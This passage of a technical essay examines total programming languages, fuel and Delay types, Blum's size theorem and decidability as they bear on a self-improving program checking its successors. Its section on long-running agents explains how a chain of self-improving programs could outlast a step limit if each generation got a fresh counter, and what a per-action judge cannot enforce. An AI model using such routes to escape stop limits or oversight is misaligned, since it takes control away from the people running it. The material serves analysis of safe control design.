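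We can avoid both kinds of waste by alternating between the two computations. After each step towards computing the limit, the new program runs one step of the original, and it leaves all its loops as soon as the original halts. A register grows by at most one per step, so if the limit exceeds the original's running time by some margin, the original halts by the time the limit is computed. The total time is then proportional to the original's running time.

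This requires more than the five Loop instructions. The language needs a way to leave a loop early, and it has to carry out each basic instruction of the original in a fixed number of steps. Plain Loop programs can't even subtract 1 from X in a fixed number of steps, since they need a loop with X passes. Every program still halts if the language adds an early exit and a subtraction instruction, because neither can make a loop run longer. If speed matters, a self-improver should therefore use a total language that has both.

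### Interpreting Loop programs one level deeper

For Loop programs, an interpreter can compute enough fuel if it only has to handle programs up to a fixed depth of nesting. By the Bounding Theorem, a program with k instructions and loops nested at most n deep finishes within k applications of the bounding function fₙ to its largest input. An interpreter for all such programs can therefore count the instructions in the text it receives, put the count in K and continue like this:

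```
T = (the largest input)
LOOP K
  (the program for fₙ, applied to T)
END
LOOP T
  (replace S with the next state)
END
```

The program for fₙ has loops nested n deep, so the first loop, which contains it, has depth n + 1. Meyer and Ritchie showed that programs at depth 2 compute exactly the elementary functions, which include factorising and the other arithmetic the simulation needs, so finding the next state takes loops nested two deep. The second loop therefore has depth 3, which is at most n + 1 when n is at least 2. So for every such n, a program nested n + 1 deep can interpret every program nested at most n deep.

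A Loop program of depth n cannot interpret every program of depth n. Programs of that depth can add one to a result, so the diagonal theorem applies to them as it does to any total language. So no Loop program can interpret programs of all depths, because it would have some depth m and would have to interpret every program of depth m.

The interpreter is extremely slow because it computes all its fuel before it starts running a program. The earlier five-instruction program makes 45 increments on inputs 3 and 4, but the interpreter would have to count past 2^65,536 before running it. The early exit described above would solve this problem.

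Suppose every generation of a self-improving program must be able to interpret any successor it might write. If the starting program p has loops nested ten deep, its candidates can be at most nine deep, their candidates at most eight deep, and so on, so there can be at most ten more generations. Starting at depth 1,000 allows more generations, but the nesting depth in p's text still sets a finite limit. At first, the reduction in depth removes little of practical use, because programs of depth 2 can already compute the functions that anyone could use in practice.

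Turner expected people to adapt easily to a hierarchy of languages in which each can interpret those below it. Programmers can switch to a higher language whenever they need a stronger interpreter, but a chain of self-improvers can only move down the hierarchy if each must interpret its successor.

When a program runs its successor under a step limit, the successor doesn't have to use a weaker language. A single Loop program with loops nested three deep can run any program in any language for t steps, if it receives t as an input. Its successor and every later generation can contain the same code.

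### A fuelled self-reducer for System T

Greg Brown's self-reducer for System T is a program of this kind. Brown lists eleven earlier self-reducers, from 1985 to 2018, all for languages with general recursion. Given a program's representation and k units of fuel, Brown's reducer, r, returns the representation of the program's normal form if k is large enough:

r k ⌜e⌝ → ⌜the normal form of e⌝, for every k ≥ F(e)

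F(e) is the number of reduction steps e needs. If e needs 12 steps, r must return the same result for 12 units of fuel and for 12,000. Without this requirement, we could cheat by defining F(e) as the code of e's normal form and letting r return its fuel.

System T has only numbers and functions, so Brown had to build every other kind of data from these. A list is a function from positions to items. A tree, such as the structure of a program, consists of a depth limit, the position of its root, and a list of nodes, each with the positions of its children. To join two trees under a new root, the program puts the new root at position 0, the nodes of one tree at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the nodes of the other at 2, 4, 6 and so on. It then updates the positions inside each node. A tree needs a depth limit because System T can repeat an operation only a number of times that is set before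 the repetition starts. A calculation on the whole tree repeats once for each level.

Nobody could write the resulting term by hand, so Brown generated it with a program in Idris 2, whose type checker guarantees that the term has the right type. The generator is 75 kibibytes, and the System T term is 336 kibibytes even in condensed form. Brown gives no running times.

Brown is also developing a more convenient language, Primrose, that translates into System T. At the time of the paper, Primrose had a type checker but no interpreter, because its data types fit badly with Idris's own requirement that programs halt. Brown considered compiling Primrose into Scheme, a universal language, as one workaround.

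Brown's definition doesn't specify what r returns when k is too small, so a self-improver might treat an unfinished result as the answer. Returning an explicit "not finished" value, like the 0 in the Loop simulation, would be safer.

The reducer can't compute its own fuel for every program either. If a System T program f could compute enough fuel from the ordinary code number of any program, then λx. r (f x) x would be a self-reducer without fuel, which Bauer's theorem rules out. So p has to get the fuel from its user, use a guess, or compute it for a particular successor.

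### Codata and the delay type

Choosing a limit in advance is awkward if nobody knows how long a task should take. The Gödel machine's proof searcher might find a useful proof after a minute, a year or never. An operating system should keep running for as long as people use it. Turner solves this by treating an operating system as a function that turns a stream of requests into a stream of responses. Streams are an example of codata, which is data that may be infinite but whose finite parts can each be computed in finite time.

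This definition produces the Fibonacci numbers, where <> puts an item at the front of a stream:

f a b = a <> f b (a + b)

The stream f 0 1 starts with 0 and continues with f 1 1, which starts with 1 and continues with f 1 2, and so on. Unlike under Turner's rule for ordinary data, the inputs may grow, but the function must produce an item before each call to itself. In *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*, Telford and Turner call this requirement productivity and want the compiler to enforce it. A program is not allowed to add up all the items of a possibly infinite stream, because it might never return a total.

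Like the rule for ordinary data, the rule for codata excludes some harmless programs. Turner found it hard to rewrite the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists the prime numbers by crossing out multiples. The program has to include a limit on the distance from one prime to the next, since otherwise the compiler can't verify that another prime will follow.

Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, used codata to model computations that may never end. McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, builds on this work with a type called Delay. A value of type Delay A is either "now a", which means the computation has finished with the answer a, or "later d", where d is another value of type Delay A. A computation that returns 8 after two steps is later (later (now 8)). One that never returns anything is:

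loop = later loop

A total language can accept this definition because each call to loop comes after a "later". McBride wrote an interpreter for the untyped lambda calculus this way in Agda, a language that checks whether programs halt. Given Ω, the term that reduces to itself forever, the interpreter produces an endless stream of "later", each in finite time. Whoever runs the interpreter decides when to stop requesting them.

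Fuel and Delay are easy to convert into each other. To run a Delay computation with n units of fuel, we look past at most n occurrences of "later". To turn a fuelled program into a Delay computation, we can run it with 0, 1, 2 and more units of fuel, and report "later" after each failure. If every attempt starts from the beginning, a program that needs 1,000 steps takes about 500,000 in total. Doubling the fuel each time reduces this to about 2,000.

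The choice between Delay and a step count is often a matter of convenience. Wadler (2018), in *Progress + Preservation = Evaluation*, considered Delay for a textbook evaluator but chose a step count because it was simpler and didn't require explaining how to reason about codata. Danielsson (2018), in *Total Definitional Interpreters for Time and Space Complexity*, used Delay to define interpreters and reason about how much time and memory programs need, including programs that never halt.

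McBride's method also lets a self-improver decide later how to run recursive calls. A program describes each recursive call as a request and specifies what to do with the reply, but not how to carry out the call. The same description can then run with fuel or as a Delay computation. If p later proves that every input leads to a finite tree of calls, the description becomes an ordinary total function, and a compiler can run it just like the original recursive program.

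McBride concludes that total and partial languages can do the same things and differ only in what they can guarantee. This is true if the system includes whoever keeps running the computation's steps. But no program within a total language can take a Delay computation and return its answer whenever there is one. Given loop, which never finishes, such a program would have to stop without an answer after checking finitely many steps, say 1,000. It would then also stop without an answer on a computation that matches loop for 1,000 steps and finishes on the next.

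A successor that takes a number and returns a number is guaranteed to produce an answer for every input. If it returns a Delay value instead, it is guaranteed only to complete its first t steps, or finish sooner, in finite time for every input and every number t. It may never produce an answer. No algorithm can decide in general whether it will, because an interpreter for a universal language also returns Delay values, so deciding this would solve the halting problem. The program p can therefore always interrupt its successor q, but it may be unable to determine whether waiting longer would help.

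A total language with codata can interpret all its own programs in this way. If the interpreter receives the program from the diagonal argument, it produces "later" forever. It finishes on an ordinary total program, but its type doesn't guarantee that, so p loses the guarantee even for successors that are certain to halt.

### Long-running agents

To stop an agent that repeatedly calls a language model, Melo and colleagues suggest using either their global execution counter or a hidden parameter in the model that forces its output to a final value when a count runs out. Either way, the agent ends in a final state, or it can end in a small set of states that it can't leave. They suggest about 2⁵ such states, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

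Their definition allows the surrounding software to keep running. Some software makes reasoning models think for longer by suppressing the marker that ends their reasoning and adding "Wait". A model in a final state would produce another end marker after every "Wait", so the process could continue forever without the model doing anything new.

A limit on each call has a different effect from a limit on the whole run. In McBride's example, two computations each take one step. Both finish if each gets one unit of fuel, but if they run as a single computation with one unit in total, the fuel runs out before it finishes. Similarly, a limit of 1,000 tokens per call doesn't limit the total tokens used by an agent that can make any number of calls.

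A self-improving program can also get around the limit if every successor starts with a new counter, because each generation halts but the chain of generations can go on forever. The counter has to carry over from one generation to the next, so that if p uses 300 of 1,000 steps, q gets the remaining 700. It also has to be stored where p and q can't change it, such as in the launcher that starts them.

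A global counter guarantees that the agent stops, but the agent may stop before it finishes its task. An agent moving a million files to a new disk might stop with half of them moved. The size of the limit also matters. Melo and colleagues suggest something like 2⁸⁰ instead of 2^1,000,000 as the time frame in which a system should be decidable. A single machine running a billion steps per second would need about 38 million years for 2⁸⁰ steps, so a limit that high would make no practical difference to an agent running on it.

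Codata is a better model for an agent that should keep working. The agent produces a stream of actions, each of which takes finite time to compute. A judge can therefore check every action before it takes effect and replace an unacceptable one with doing nothing, however long the agent runs. Melo and colleagues warn that if a system never halts, its output may never reach the judge function, which is true of an agent that produces only a single output at the end.

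A judge that remembers earlier actions can also enforce some rules about the whole run. For instance, it can keep the agent from spending more than $100 in total by blocking any payment that would exceed the limit. But it can't ensure that the agent eventually answers every customer. However long a customer has waited, the agent might still answer, so no single action breaks the rule and the judge has nothing to block.

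## How much longer programs become

A total language has no program for some total functions, and for others its shortest program is much longer than the one a universal language needs. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that no computable function limits how much longer the program can be. The extra length matters because a self-improving program has to store and check the text of every successor it writes.

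### Blum's size theorem

Take the size of a program to be the number of characters in its text, and choose any increasing computable function b, such as b(s) = 2ˢ. For any suitable total language L, there is then a function d with these properties:

- A program of some size s in a universal language computes d.
- L also has programs for d.
- All of L's programs for d are longer than b(s).

L is suitable if its membership test is decidable and it can express every finite table, which here means a function that returns 0 on all but finitely many inputs. Loop programs can do this. The following one returns 1 if X is 0, and 0 otherwise:

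```
Z = 0
Z = Z + 1
LOOP X
  Z = 0
END
X = Z
```

To test for the input 5 instead of 0, a program can similarly check that neither X − 5 nor 5 − X is above 0. A longer program can work through a whole table, one entry at a time.

Tables can take up far more space than rules. Veldhuizen's *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, a paper on programs that write programs, gives the example of a program that returns x + 1 if x is below 10^100 and otherwise loops forever. The program takes a few lines in C. In a language whose programs are only lists of inputs and outputs, it would need 10^100 entries, too many to fit in the observable universe. Blum's proof shows that a universal language can generate some tables from a short rule, although L has no short program for them.

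### The proof

The short program, D, contains a number k written in ordinary digits. The rest of its text is the same for every k. Suppose the rest has 2,000 characters and k is 3,000. D then has 2,004 characters, which is less than k. On input x, it does the following:

1. It computes N = b(k).
2. It lists all programs of L with at most N characters and numbers them from 0. Let M be how many there are.
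3. If x is M or more, it returns 0.
4. Otherwise, it runs program x on input x. It returns 1 if the result is 0, and 0 if the result is anything else.

D always halts, because the list is finite and every program on it halts. Let d be the function that D computes. If the list contained only the four programs from the earlier diagonal table (double the input, return 7, square the input, add one), running each on its own number would give 0, 7, 4 and 4. Then d would return 1 on input 0 and 0 on every other input, so the Loop program above would compute it.

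Since d returns 0 on every input from M onwards, a finite table can specify it, and L has a program for it. But no program on the list computes d, because d and program x give different results on input x. The list contains every program of L with at most N characters, so L's shortest program for d is longer than b(3,000) characters. Because b is increasing, that program is also longer than b(2,004) characters, where 2,004 is the length of D.

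If b(s) is 2ˢ, L's shortest program for d has more than 2^3,000 characters, a number with 904 digits. The observable universe contains fewer than 10^100 atoms, so nobody could store this program. Replacing 2ˢ with a tower of exponents adds only a few characters to D. Larger values of k give L infinitely many such functions.

An evaluator for L's programs can be written in D but not in L. A program in L can still list the evaluator's results for finitely many inputs, but it must be very long.

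### The running time of the short program

D's text is short, but D takes an enormous amount of time to run. For inputs of M or more, it finds M and then returns 0. Finding M takes the same work every time, so it makes little difference for large enough inputs. On smaller inputs, D also runs one of the listed programs, and some of those take far longer than anyone could wait.

Constable (1970), in *On the Size of Programs in Subrecursive Formalisms*, and later Albert Meyer refined Blum's theorem for restricted languages. In one refinement, the short program has to be slow on only finitely many inputs. According to Bagchi (1972), in *Economy of descriptions and minimal indices*, Meyer also showed that a more powerful language can save any computable amount of program size "for even very simple functions". The function d is an example, since it returns only 0 and 1, and always 0 after a certain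 point.

A program in a universal language can be much shorter than every equivalent Loop program only if it runs for a very long time on some inputs. Suppose a program r in a universal language always finishes within t(x) steps on input x, and a Loop program computes t. Meyer and Ritchie's flag construction turns r into a Loop program for the same function by repeating a flagged copy of r's instructions t(x) times. The new program's length is at most a fixed multiple of r's, plus the length of the program for t. If each instruction becomes ten lines, a 100-line program that finishes within 2ˣ steps becomes a Loop program of about 1,000 lines, plus a few lines to compute 2ˣ.

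So a program gets enormously longer in Loop only if no short Loop program computes a large enough step limit for it. Any Loop program that computes such a limit for D must be enormous, because otherwise the construction would produce a program for d shorter than N. A Loop program of about 5,000 lines can compute f₁₀₀₀(x + 3), where f₁₀₀₀ is the thousandth of Meyer and Ritchie's bounding functions. So if b(s) = 2ˢ, D must take more than f₁₀₀₀(x + 3) steps on some input x. Even f₁₀₀₀(3) is far more steps than any computer could carry out.

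No self-improver could use D on such an input. If its successors only have to finish within a reasonable time limit that can be stated briefly, Blum's theorem does not imply that their programs must become enormously longer.

### The greatest common divisor in System T

In *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems*, Harper combines Blum's theorem with a more ordinary example, the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A universal language can compute it with four equations:

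gcd(m, 0) = m

gcd(0, n) = n

gcd(m, n) = gcd(m − n, n) if m ≥ n

gcd(m, n) = gcd(m, n − m) if m < n

Harper's version leaves out the case where m and n are equal. For 12 and 8, the calls are gcd(12, 8), gcd(4, 8), gcd(4, 4) and gcd(0, 4), and the answer is 4. The recursion always ends because the sum of the two numbers falls with each call, in this case from 20 to 12, 8 and then 4.

These sums fall by 8, 4 and 4, but System T's recursor can only go down by one, so it can't express the equations directly. One solution is to use a counter that starts at m + n, like Turner's countdown for Euclid's algorithm. Each pass lowers the counter by one and, if neither number is 0, carries out one of the subtractions. By the time the counter reaches 0, one number is 0 and the other is the answer.

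Harper calls the counter a "timer" and argues that it is always present somewhere when System T imitates more general recursion. A library can hide it from the programmer, but the program still runs more slowly. With inputs 12 and 8, the counter makes the program loop 20 times to do three subtractions, and with 1,000,000 and 500,000 it loops 1,500,000 times to do two subtractions.

Even System T can avoid much of this waste. Its recursor can return functions, so each stage of the recursion can be a function that takes the current pair of numbers and either returns the answer or passes a smaller pair to the next stage. If the computer evaluates only what it needs, it skips the remaining stages once it has the answer, though it still has to keep the counter.

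Harper accepts that a more serious total language could avoid such penalties, for instance by storing numbers in binary and allowing recursive calls on half the input. The example is much milder than the cases in Blum's theorem, because the counter adds only a few lines to the program. It shows that a total language can be awkward for a common task, but not that the program must become huge.

According to Harper, Blum's theorem holds because a program in a total language must contain its own termination proof, and some proofs are very complicated. The Collatz procedure, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, may be an example. In 2014 Harper expected that any eventual proof that it always reaches 1 would be "quite nasty", and that a program for it in a language like System T would have to reflect this.

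A program in a total language can use a large enough step limit instead of containing a proof that its procedure halts. Suppose a thousand-page proof showed that a procedure always finishes within 2ˣ steps. A program in a total language could run the procedure for up to 2ˣ steps, and the limit would add only a few lines. The program would halt even if nobody had found the proof. The proof would be needed only to know that the program never stops before the procedure finishes, and it could stay outside the code.

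### How often the long programs matter

Harper acknowledges that Blum's theorem proves only that bad cases exist, so one can always argue that they never arise in practice. The functions in the proof support this argument, since nobody would want a table of the reversed answers of every program up to a certain size. Veldhuizen thinks whether the loss matters in practice depends on what the programs are for.

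Less artificial examples do exist in very weak languages. Regular expressions describe patterns in text, with "|" for "or" and "*" for "repeated any number of times". Veldhuizen gives this expression for texts that contain an odd number of a's and an even number of b's, here split over two lines:

```
((a|ba(aa)*b)(b(aa)*b)*(a|ba(aa)*b)|b(aa)*b)*
(a|ba(aa)*b)(b(aa)*b)*
```

An ordinary program needs only two switches. It flips one at every a and the other at every b, then checks their positions when the text ends. Veldhuizen says that for some other patterns, a regular expression needs 10^100 times as many characters as a program in C.

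Loop can express a program with two switches, so such a program doesn't require a universal language. A self-improver that finds its programs getting too long can therefore move to a stronger total language. Bagchi notes that, even for functions both can define, primitive recursion is often less concise than double recursion, which recurses on two inputs at once.

The bounding functions are an extreme example. A Loop program for f₁₀₀₀ must nest loops 1,000 deep, so it has at least 2,000 lines of LOOP and END. In System T, a single short program takes n and x and returns fₙ(x). Setting n to 10 × 10 × 10 gives f₁₀₀₀, and setting it to 10^100 takes only slightly more text. A Loop program for the function with index 10^100 would need at least 2 × 10^100 lines, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

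The savings for everyday programs are smaller but more useful. If p has to sort lists of 50 different types of item, it may need 50 copies of the sorting function in a language with simple types, but only one in System F.

However, Blum's theorem applies to each of these total languages too, so each has some programs that are much longer than their equivalents in a universal language. A stronger total language makes some programs shorter, but there is still no computable limit on how much longer the others can be.

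Finding the program in L may also be hard, even if it is short. Suppose p has found a program r in a universal language and rewrites it in L, proving at each step that the function stays the same. Since every program in L halts, p has by the end proved that r always halts. Rewriting r in this way is therefore at least as hard as proving that it halts.

Veldhuizen proves this for a broad class of properties and concludes that no automatic process can do such rewriting in general. The rewritten program may also be as long as the proof. Veldhuizen adds that human programmers may still prefer rewriting, because many find proofs intimidating but enjoy ingenious puzzles. These reasons do not obviously apply to a self-improving program.

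### General code with a separate termination proof

If p has to prove that r halts anyway, it can keep r as it is and attach the proof. Veldhuizen describes a language in which every program consists of code and a proof that the code has a required property. A checker accepts the program only if the proof is correct, and the computer then runs only the code. If the required property is halting, the guarantee is the same as in a total language, because the checker always finishes and every program it accepts halts.

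NuPRL also separates the code from the proof. Its core theory requires a termination proof before it gives a function its type. An extension with what Harper calls "bar types" allows programs that may not halt. In both cases the proof does not affect how fast the code runs.

Lean and Rocq, two widely used proof assistants, offer a similar method called well-founded recursion. The programmer chooses a measure that can't go on decreasing forever, such as a natural number, and proves that every recursive call makes it smaller. For gcd, the measure is m + n. The equations make a recursive call only when both numbers are above 0, so the proof needs just two facts:

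(m − n) + n = m < m + n, if m ≥ n

m + (n − m) = n < m + n, if m < n

Lean can usually prove simple facts like these automatically. Its compiler then produces code from the four equations, with no counter. In Rocq's logic, the function recurses on a proof that the measure can't decrease forever, and each call uses a smaller part of that proof. The proof plays the same role as Harper's timer, but Rocq removes it when extracting code for an ordinary compiler. The proof can still slow down evaluation inside the logic.

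Separate proofs make the running code shorter, but Blum's theorem still applies to the code and proof together, because an algorithm can list all correct pairs of code and proof. If the proofs are in Peano arithmetic and D is changed to list pairs with a combined length of at most 2^3,000 characters, D still has about 2,000 characters. Peano arithmetic can prove that D always halts, using a proof that traces the computation on each of the first M inputs and shows that D returns 0 on all the others.

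But any such proof must have almost 2^3,000 characters. If it were shorter, D and its proof would be one of the pairs on D's own list, and D would have to give a different answer from itself. Second-order arithmetic has a shorter proof because it can prove in general that every program on the list halts. For D, p would have to move to a stronger theory, much as it might move to a stronger language when its programs got too long. For a program like gcd, a two-line proof is enough in either theory.

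### Proofs written by AI

How much work this approach takes depends on how easily p can find the proofs. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) describes a project in which the AI model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs in Agda about programs and what a formal theory can prove about them. Coquand wrote none of the code.

Gregory Chaitin proved that, for a large enough number B, a consistent theory can't prove of any particular number that every program that outputs it is longer than B characters. The argument uses a program that goes through the theory's theorems until it finds one of this form, and then outputs the number. Apart from the digits of B, the program's text is fixed. If the fixed part has 1,000 characters and B is 2,000, the program has 1,004 characters. If the theory did prove such a statement, the program would find one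 and output its number. That statement would then be false, because the program is shorter than 2,000 characters.

The program's code doesn't ensure that the search ends. The search ends only if the theory proves a statement of the right form, and the argument assumes it does to reach a contradiction. Coquand points out that when a program's termination proof is external, there is no limit to how much shorter the program can be, because its size doesn't depend on how long it runs.

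To formalise the argument, Claude had to simulate programs in a weak form of arithmetic that has only primitive recursive functions, so no single function in it can evaluate them all. Claude designed a step-by-step simulator without any suggestion from Coquand, but got stuck on finding how many steps each function needs. Coquand then suggested a method due to Robin Gandy and William Howard. For each function f, the method uses the same recursion to build a second function that gives at least as many steps as f needs. With this suggestion alone, Claude completed that part of the proof.

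A self-improver could use the same method to work out how much fuel would be enough for a particular primitive recursive successor. But it might have to come up with the method on its own. Coquand says current models need constant supervision for such work, and we can't tell from a single project how often Claude would succeed without it.

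## What can be decided about a successor that is known to halt

Even if a self-improving program p has proved that its successor q halts on every input, it still has to find out whether q's answers are right. Melo and colleagues claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties, including alignment, are decidable in principle, though deciding them may take far too long. This is true if q can receive only finitely many different inputs, but false if the length of its inputs is unlimited, even for Loop programs.

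### Undecidable questions about programs that always halt

Let M be any program that takes no input, written in a universal language. Loop programs can simulate any program for a given number of steps, so we can write a Loop program that takes a number t, runs M for at most t steps, and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, and it returns 1 on some input if and only if M halts. An algorithm that could decide whether a Loop program returns 1 on some input would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists in any language.

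The same construction works for sorting. Given a list of t items, let q first run M for t steps. If M hasn't halted by then, q sorts the list; otherwise, it returns the list unchanged. This q always halts, and it sorts every list if and only if M never halts. If M halts after a trillion steps, q makes no mistakes on lists of fewer than a trillion items, so no realistic amount of testing would reveal the problem.

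Guaranteed halting makes mistakes easier to confirm. If a total program q sorts some list wrongly, p will eventually find that list by trying all lists in order, because every run ends. If q were written in a universal language, it might loop forever on some list, and p could never confirm this just by waiting.

Matos compares the difficulty of such questions for total and partial functions in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016). A halting guarantee makes some of them easier and leaves others as hard as before:

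| Question | If q is a Loop program | If q is any program |
|---|---|---|
| Does q return 0 on at least one input? | An algorithm can confirm "yes" | An algorithm can confirm "yes" |
| Does q return 0 on every input? | An algorithm can confirm "no" | No algorithm can confirm either answer in general |
| Does q compute the same function as another program of the same kind? | An algorithm can confirm "no" | No algorithm can confirm either answer in general |
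| Does q return 0 on infinitely many inputs? | No algorithm can confirm either answer in general | No algorithm can confirm either answer in general |

None of the four questions is decidable, even for Loop programs. Matos also considers whether some permitted input makes q produce an output that passes a given test. This is decidable if there are finitely many permitted inputs, since p can try them all. If there are infinitely many, it is undecidable as long as some outputs pass the test and others fail.

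### The limits of code improvement

A self-improver may want to know whether it can make a program faster or simpler. Meyer and Ritchie looked at this question for Loop programs, starting with ones like this, where P can be any Loop program:

```
T = 0
LOOP T
  P
END
```

The loop never runs, so the program executes one instruction, however deeply nested P is. The Bounding Theorem, which limits running time by a program's length and nesting depth, can therefore give a huge limit for a program that finishes at once. An algorithm can easily recognise this pattern, but Meyer and Ritchie proved that, for nesting depths of three or more, no algorithm can recognise every program that runs much faster than its depth suggests.

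We can see why from a program that does the following on input x:

1. It runs M for x steps.
2. It sets Y to x if M has halted, and to 0 otherwise.
3. It returns f₃(Y), which is a tower of Y twos.

The third step needs loops nested three deep. If M never halts, Y is always 0 and the program always returns 1. Its running time is then the time it takes to simulate M, which is at most a fixed number of applications of f₂. If M halts, the program computes a tower of x twos for every large enough x, which takes longer than any fixed number of applications of f₂. An algorithm that distinguished the two cases would solve the halting problem.

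The same example shows that no perfect code improver can exist. Meyer and Ritchie define an improvement as a change that reduces the nesting depth or the number of instructions without increasing the running time. If M never halts, two instructions, X = 0 and X = X + 1, can replace the whole program. If M halts, every Loop program for the same function needs loops nested at least three deep. An algorithm that always found the version with the least nesting would therefore decide whether M halts.

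As a result, p can't write one optimiser that finds every improvement, and it can't in general determine whether any remain, but it can still make some. Compilers in 1967 already removed obvious waste, such as two consecutive instructions that each clear a register and load a new value. If p has a list of such changes and a proof that each preserves the program's function, it can apply them safely and add new ones whenever it finds them. Missing an improvement only leaves q slower or longer than necessary, which is much less serious than accepting a q that gives wrong answers.

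### Decidable properties and the length of a program

Rice's theorem doesn't fully carry over to total languages, where some properties of the function that a program computes are decidable. Matos (2015) gives an example in *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primite recursive functions*. If n is q's output on input 0, p can decide whether q's outputs on inputs 1 to n are all prime by running q on inputs 0 to n.

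For this question, p doesn't need to read q's text. Matos conjectured that the text never helps, so that an algorithm that reads it can decide no more properties of primitive recursive functions than one that can only run the program. Mathieu Hoyrup found a counterexample. Consider this property of a Loop program q:

For every n, some Loop program of at most n + 100 characters gives the same outputs as q on the first n inputs.

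Suppose q has 300 characters. If n is 200 or more, q is such a program, so p has to check only the values of n below 200. For each of these, p can list all Loop programs of at most n + 100 characters and run them on the first n inputs. Every run halts, so the whole check takes a finite but enormous time. In a universal language this method would fail, because some of the listed programs might never halt.

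Running q isn't enough to decide whether a program of the permitted length computes its function. There are only finitely many such programs, so however many outputs p checks, the next could be a number that none of them would give. No number of test runs could establish that a program of 300 characters computes the function, but p can establish this by reading q's text.

Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, proved that q's text helps only by giving an upper limit on q's length. Suppose an algorithm can confirm from q's text that q's function has some property. A second algorithm can confirm the same thing by running q, if it also knows an upper limit on q's length. It lists all programs up to that length and works on them in parallel, crossing out a program if its output differs from q's on some input and ticking it if the first algorithm confirms that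 its function has the property. Once every program is ticked or crossed out, q's function must have the property, because q is on the list and can't have been crossed out.

Hoyrup used this to describe all the decidable properties, not only for Loop programs but for any listable class, such as the functions that Peano arithmetic proves total. They are built from two basic kinds of condition:

- The function gives particular outputs on the first few inputs.
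- For every n, a program of size at most h(n) gives the function's first n outputs. Here h can be any computable function that never decreases and grows without limit, such as n + 100.

An algorithm can confirm a property whenever it holds if and only if the property is equivalent to at least one alternative holding from a computable, possibly infinite list, with each alternative combining one condition of each kind. A property is decidable if both it and its negation have this form. Hoyrup returned to the subject in *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions* (2016).

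These properties are of little use to a self-improver. It rarely matters whether q's outputs have a short description, and "q sorts every list" isn't decidable. But Hoyrup's theorem applies only to tests that give the same verdict on all programs for the same function. A proof checker can give different verdicts on two such programs, accepting a sorting program that comes with a correct proof and rejecting another that comes without one.

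### Finite inputs

Melo and colleagues' claim is correct for the case they have in mind, a neural network that takes inputs of exactly L bits. Such a network has 2ᴸ possible inputs, so p can run it on every one and check whether a judge function J always accepts the output. They describe this problem as decidable but intractable.

At a billion tests per second, checking every input takes about 4 seconds for L = 32, but about 585 years for L = 64. A list of three 32-bit numbers has 96 bits, so testing a sorting program on all such lists would take about 2.5 trillion years.

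Given enough time, p can decide whether q halts even if q is written in a universal language, as long as q runs on a computer with limited memory. A computer with m bits of memory in total has only 2ᵐ possible states, so if q runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a finite computer requires a much larger one, but counting to 2ᵐ takes only about m extra bits, so the main obstacle is time. A guarantee that q halts is still useful because p doesn't have to wait 2ᵐ steps to rule out an endless loop.

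Programs with a simple structure may need far fewer tests. Melo and colleagues suggest a method for neural networks that are linear within each of many regions of possible inputs. Instead of testing every input, p could check each region, although a large network may have too many regions to check as well.

A more extreme example is a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each compare the items in two fixed positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. A network that sorts every list of n zeros and ones also sorts every list of n items of any kind. Checking a network for 32 items therefore takes 2³² tests, or about 4 seconds, whereas testing it on every list of 32 numbers with 32 bits each would take 2¹⁰²⁴ tests.

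### Classes whose behaviour is decidable

In some classes, p can decide what a program does on infinitely many inputs, but these classes are much weaker than ordinary programming languages.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads a text one character at a time, changes state after each character, and accepts or rejects the text according to its final state. The earlier program with two switches, which checks for an odd number of a's and an even number of b's, is a finite automaton with four states. Suppose q is meant to do the same job and has ten states. The two automata then have at most 40 combinations of states. If they disagree on a text of 40 characters or more, some combination occurs twice while they read it. Cutting out the characters between the two occurrences gives a shorter text on which they still disagree. So if they disagree at all, they disagree on a text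 of fewer than 40 characters. An algorithm can quickly find such a text, or show that none exists, by exploring the combinations.

A finite automaton can count only up to a fixed limit. It therefore can't check that every LOOP in a program has a matching END, because that requires counting the open loops, however many there are. If p's successor q had to be a finite automaton, p could decide exactly which texts q accepts, but q couldn't even check the syntax of a Loop program.

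Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the natural numbers with addition and comparison but without multiplication of one variable by another. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every statement in it. We can translate a program into a formula of this theory if it only adds, compares and branches, and has no loops. Suppose q is such a program, meant to sort five numbers. We can also write a formula saying that the output is in ascending order and is one of the 120 rearrangements of the input, so p can decide whether q correctly sorts every list of five numbers, however large the numbers are. The algorithm can be very slow on complicated statements, and these programs can't multiply two inputs or sort lists of arbitrary length. Adding multiplication to the theory gives the language of Peano arithmetic, in which no algorithm can decide which statements are true.

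Loop programs without nested loops are another such class. This one divides X by 2 and rounds down, leaving the result in A:

```
LOOP X
  T = A
  A = B
  B = T
  B = B + 1
END
```

Starting from 0 and 0, A and B become 0 and 1, then 1 and 1, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 2. Each pass can only copy, clear and increment registers, so the result of many passes follows a regular pattern. Here, A is x/2 if x is even and (x − 1)/2 if x is odd. Except possibly on small inputs, every program at this depth follows a repeating pattern of linear formulas. Two linear formulas that agree on a few suitable inputs agree everywhere, so p can compare two such programs by testing finitely many inputs.

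The number of tests may be very large because the pattern can take a long time to repeat. Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980) classified the comparison as NP-complete in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence*, so probably no algorithm is fast for every pair of programs. The linear formulas also never have negative coefficients, so loop programs of depth one can't subtract one input from another or sort even two numbers.

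The equivalence problem becomes undecidable in slightly stronger languages. According to Tsichritzis's *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970), no algorithm can decide whether two Loop programs of depth two compute the same function. Beck, at the University of Karlsruhe, showed that the problem stays decidable at depth one if the language gains an instruction that subtracts 1, but becomes undecidable if the language also gains an instruction that adds two registers.

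The addition instruction makes such a difference because a single loop can then multiply:

```
LOOP Y
  Z = Z + X
END
```

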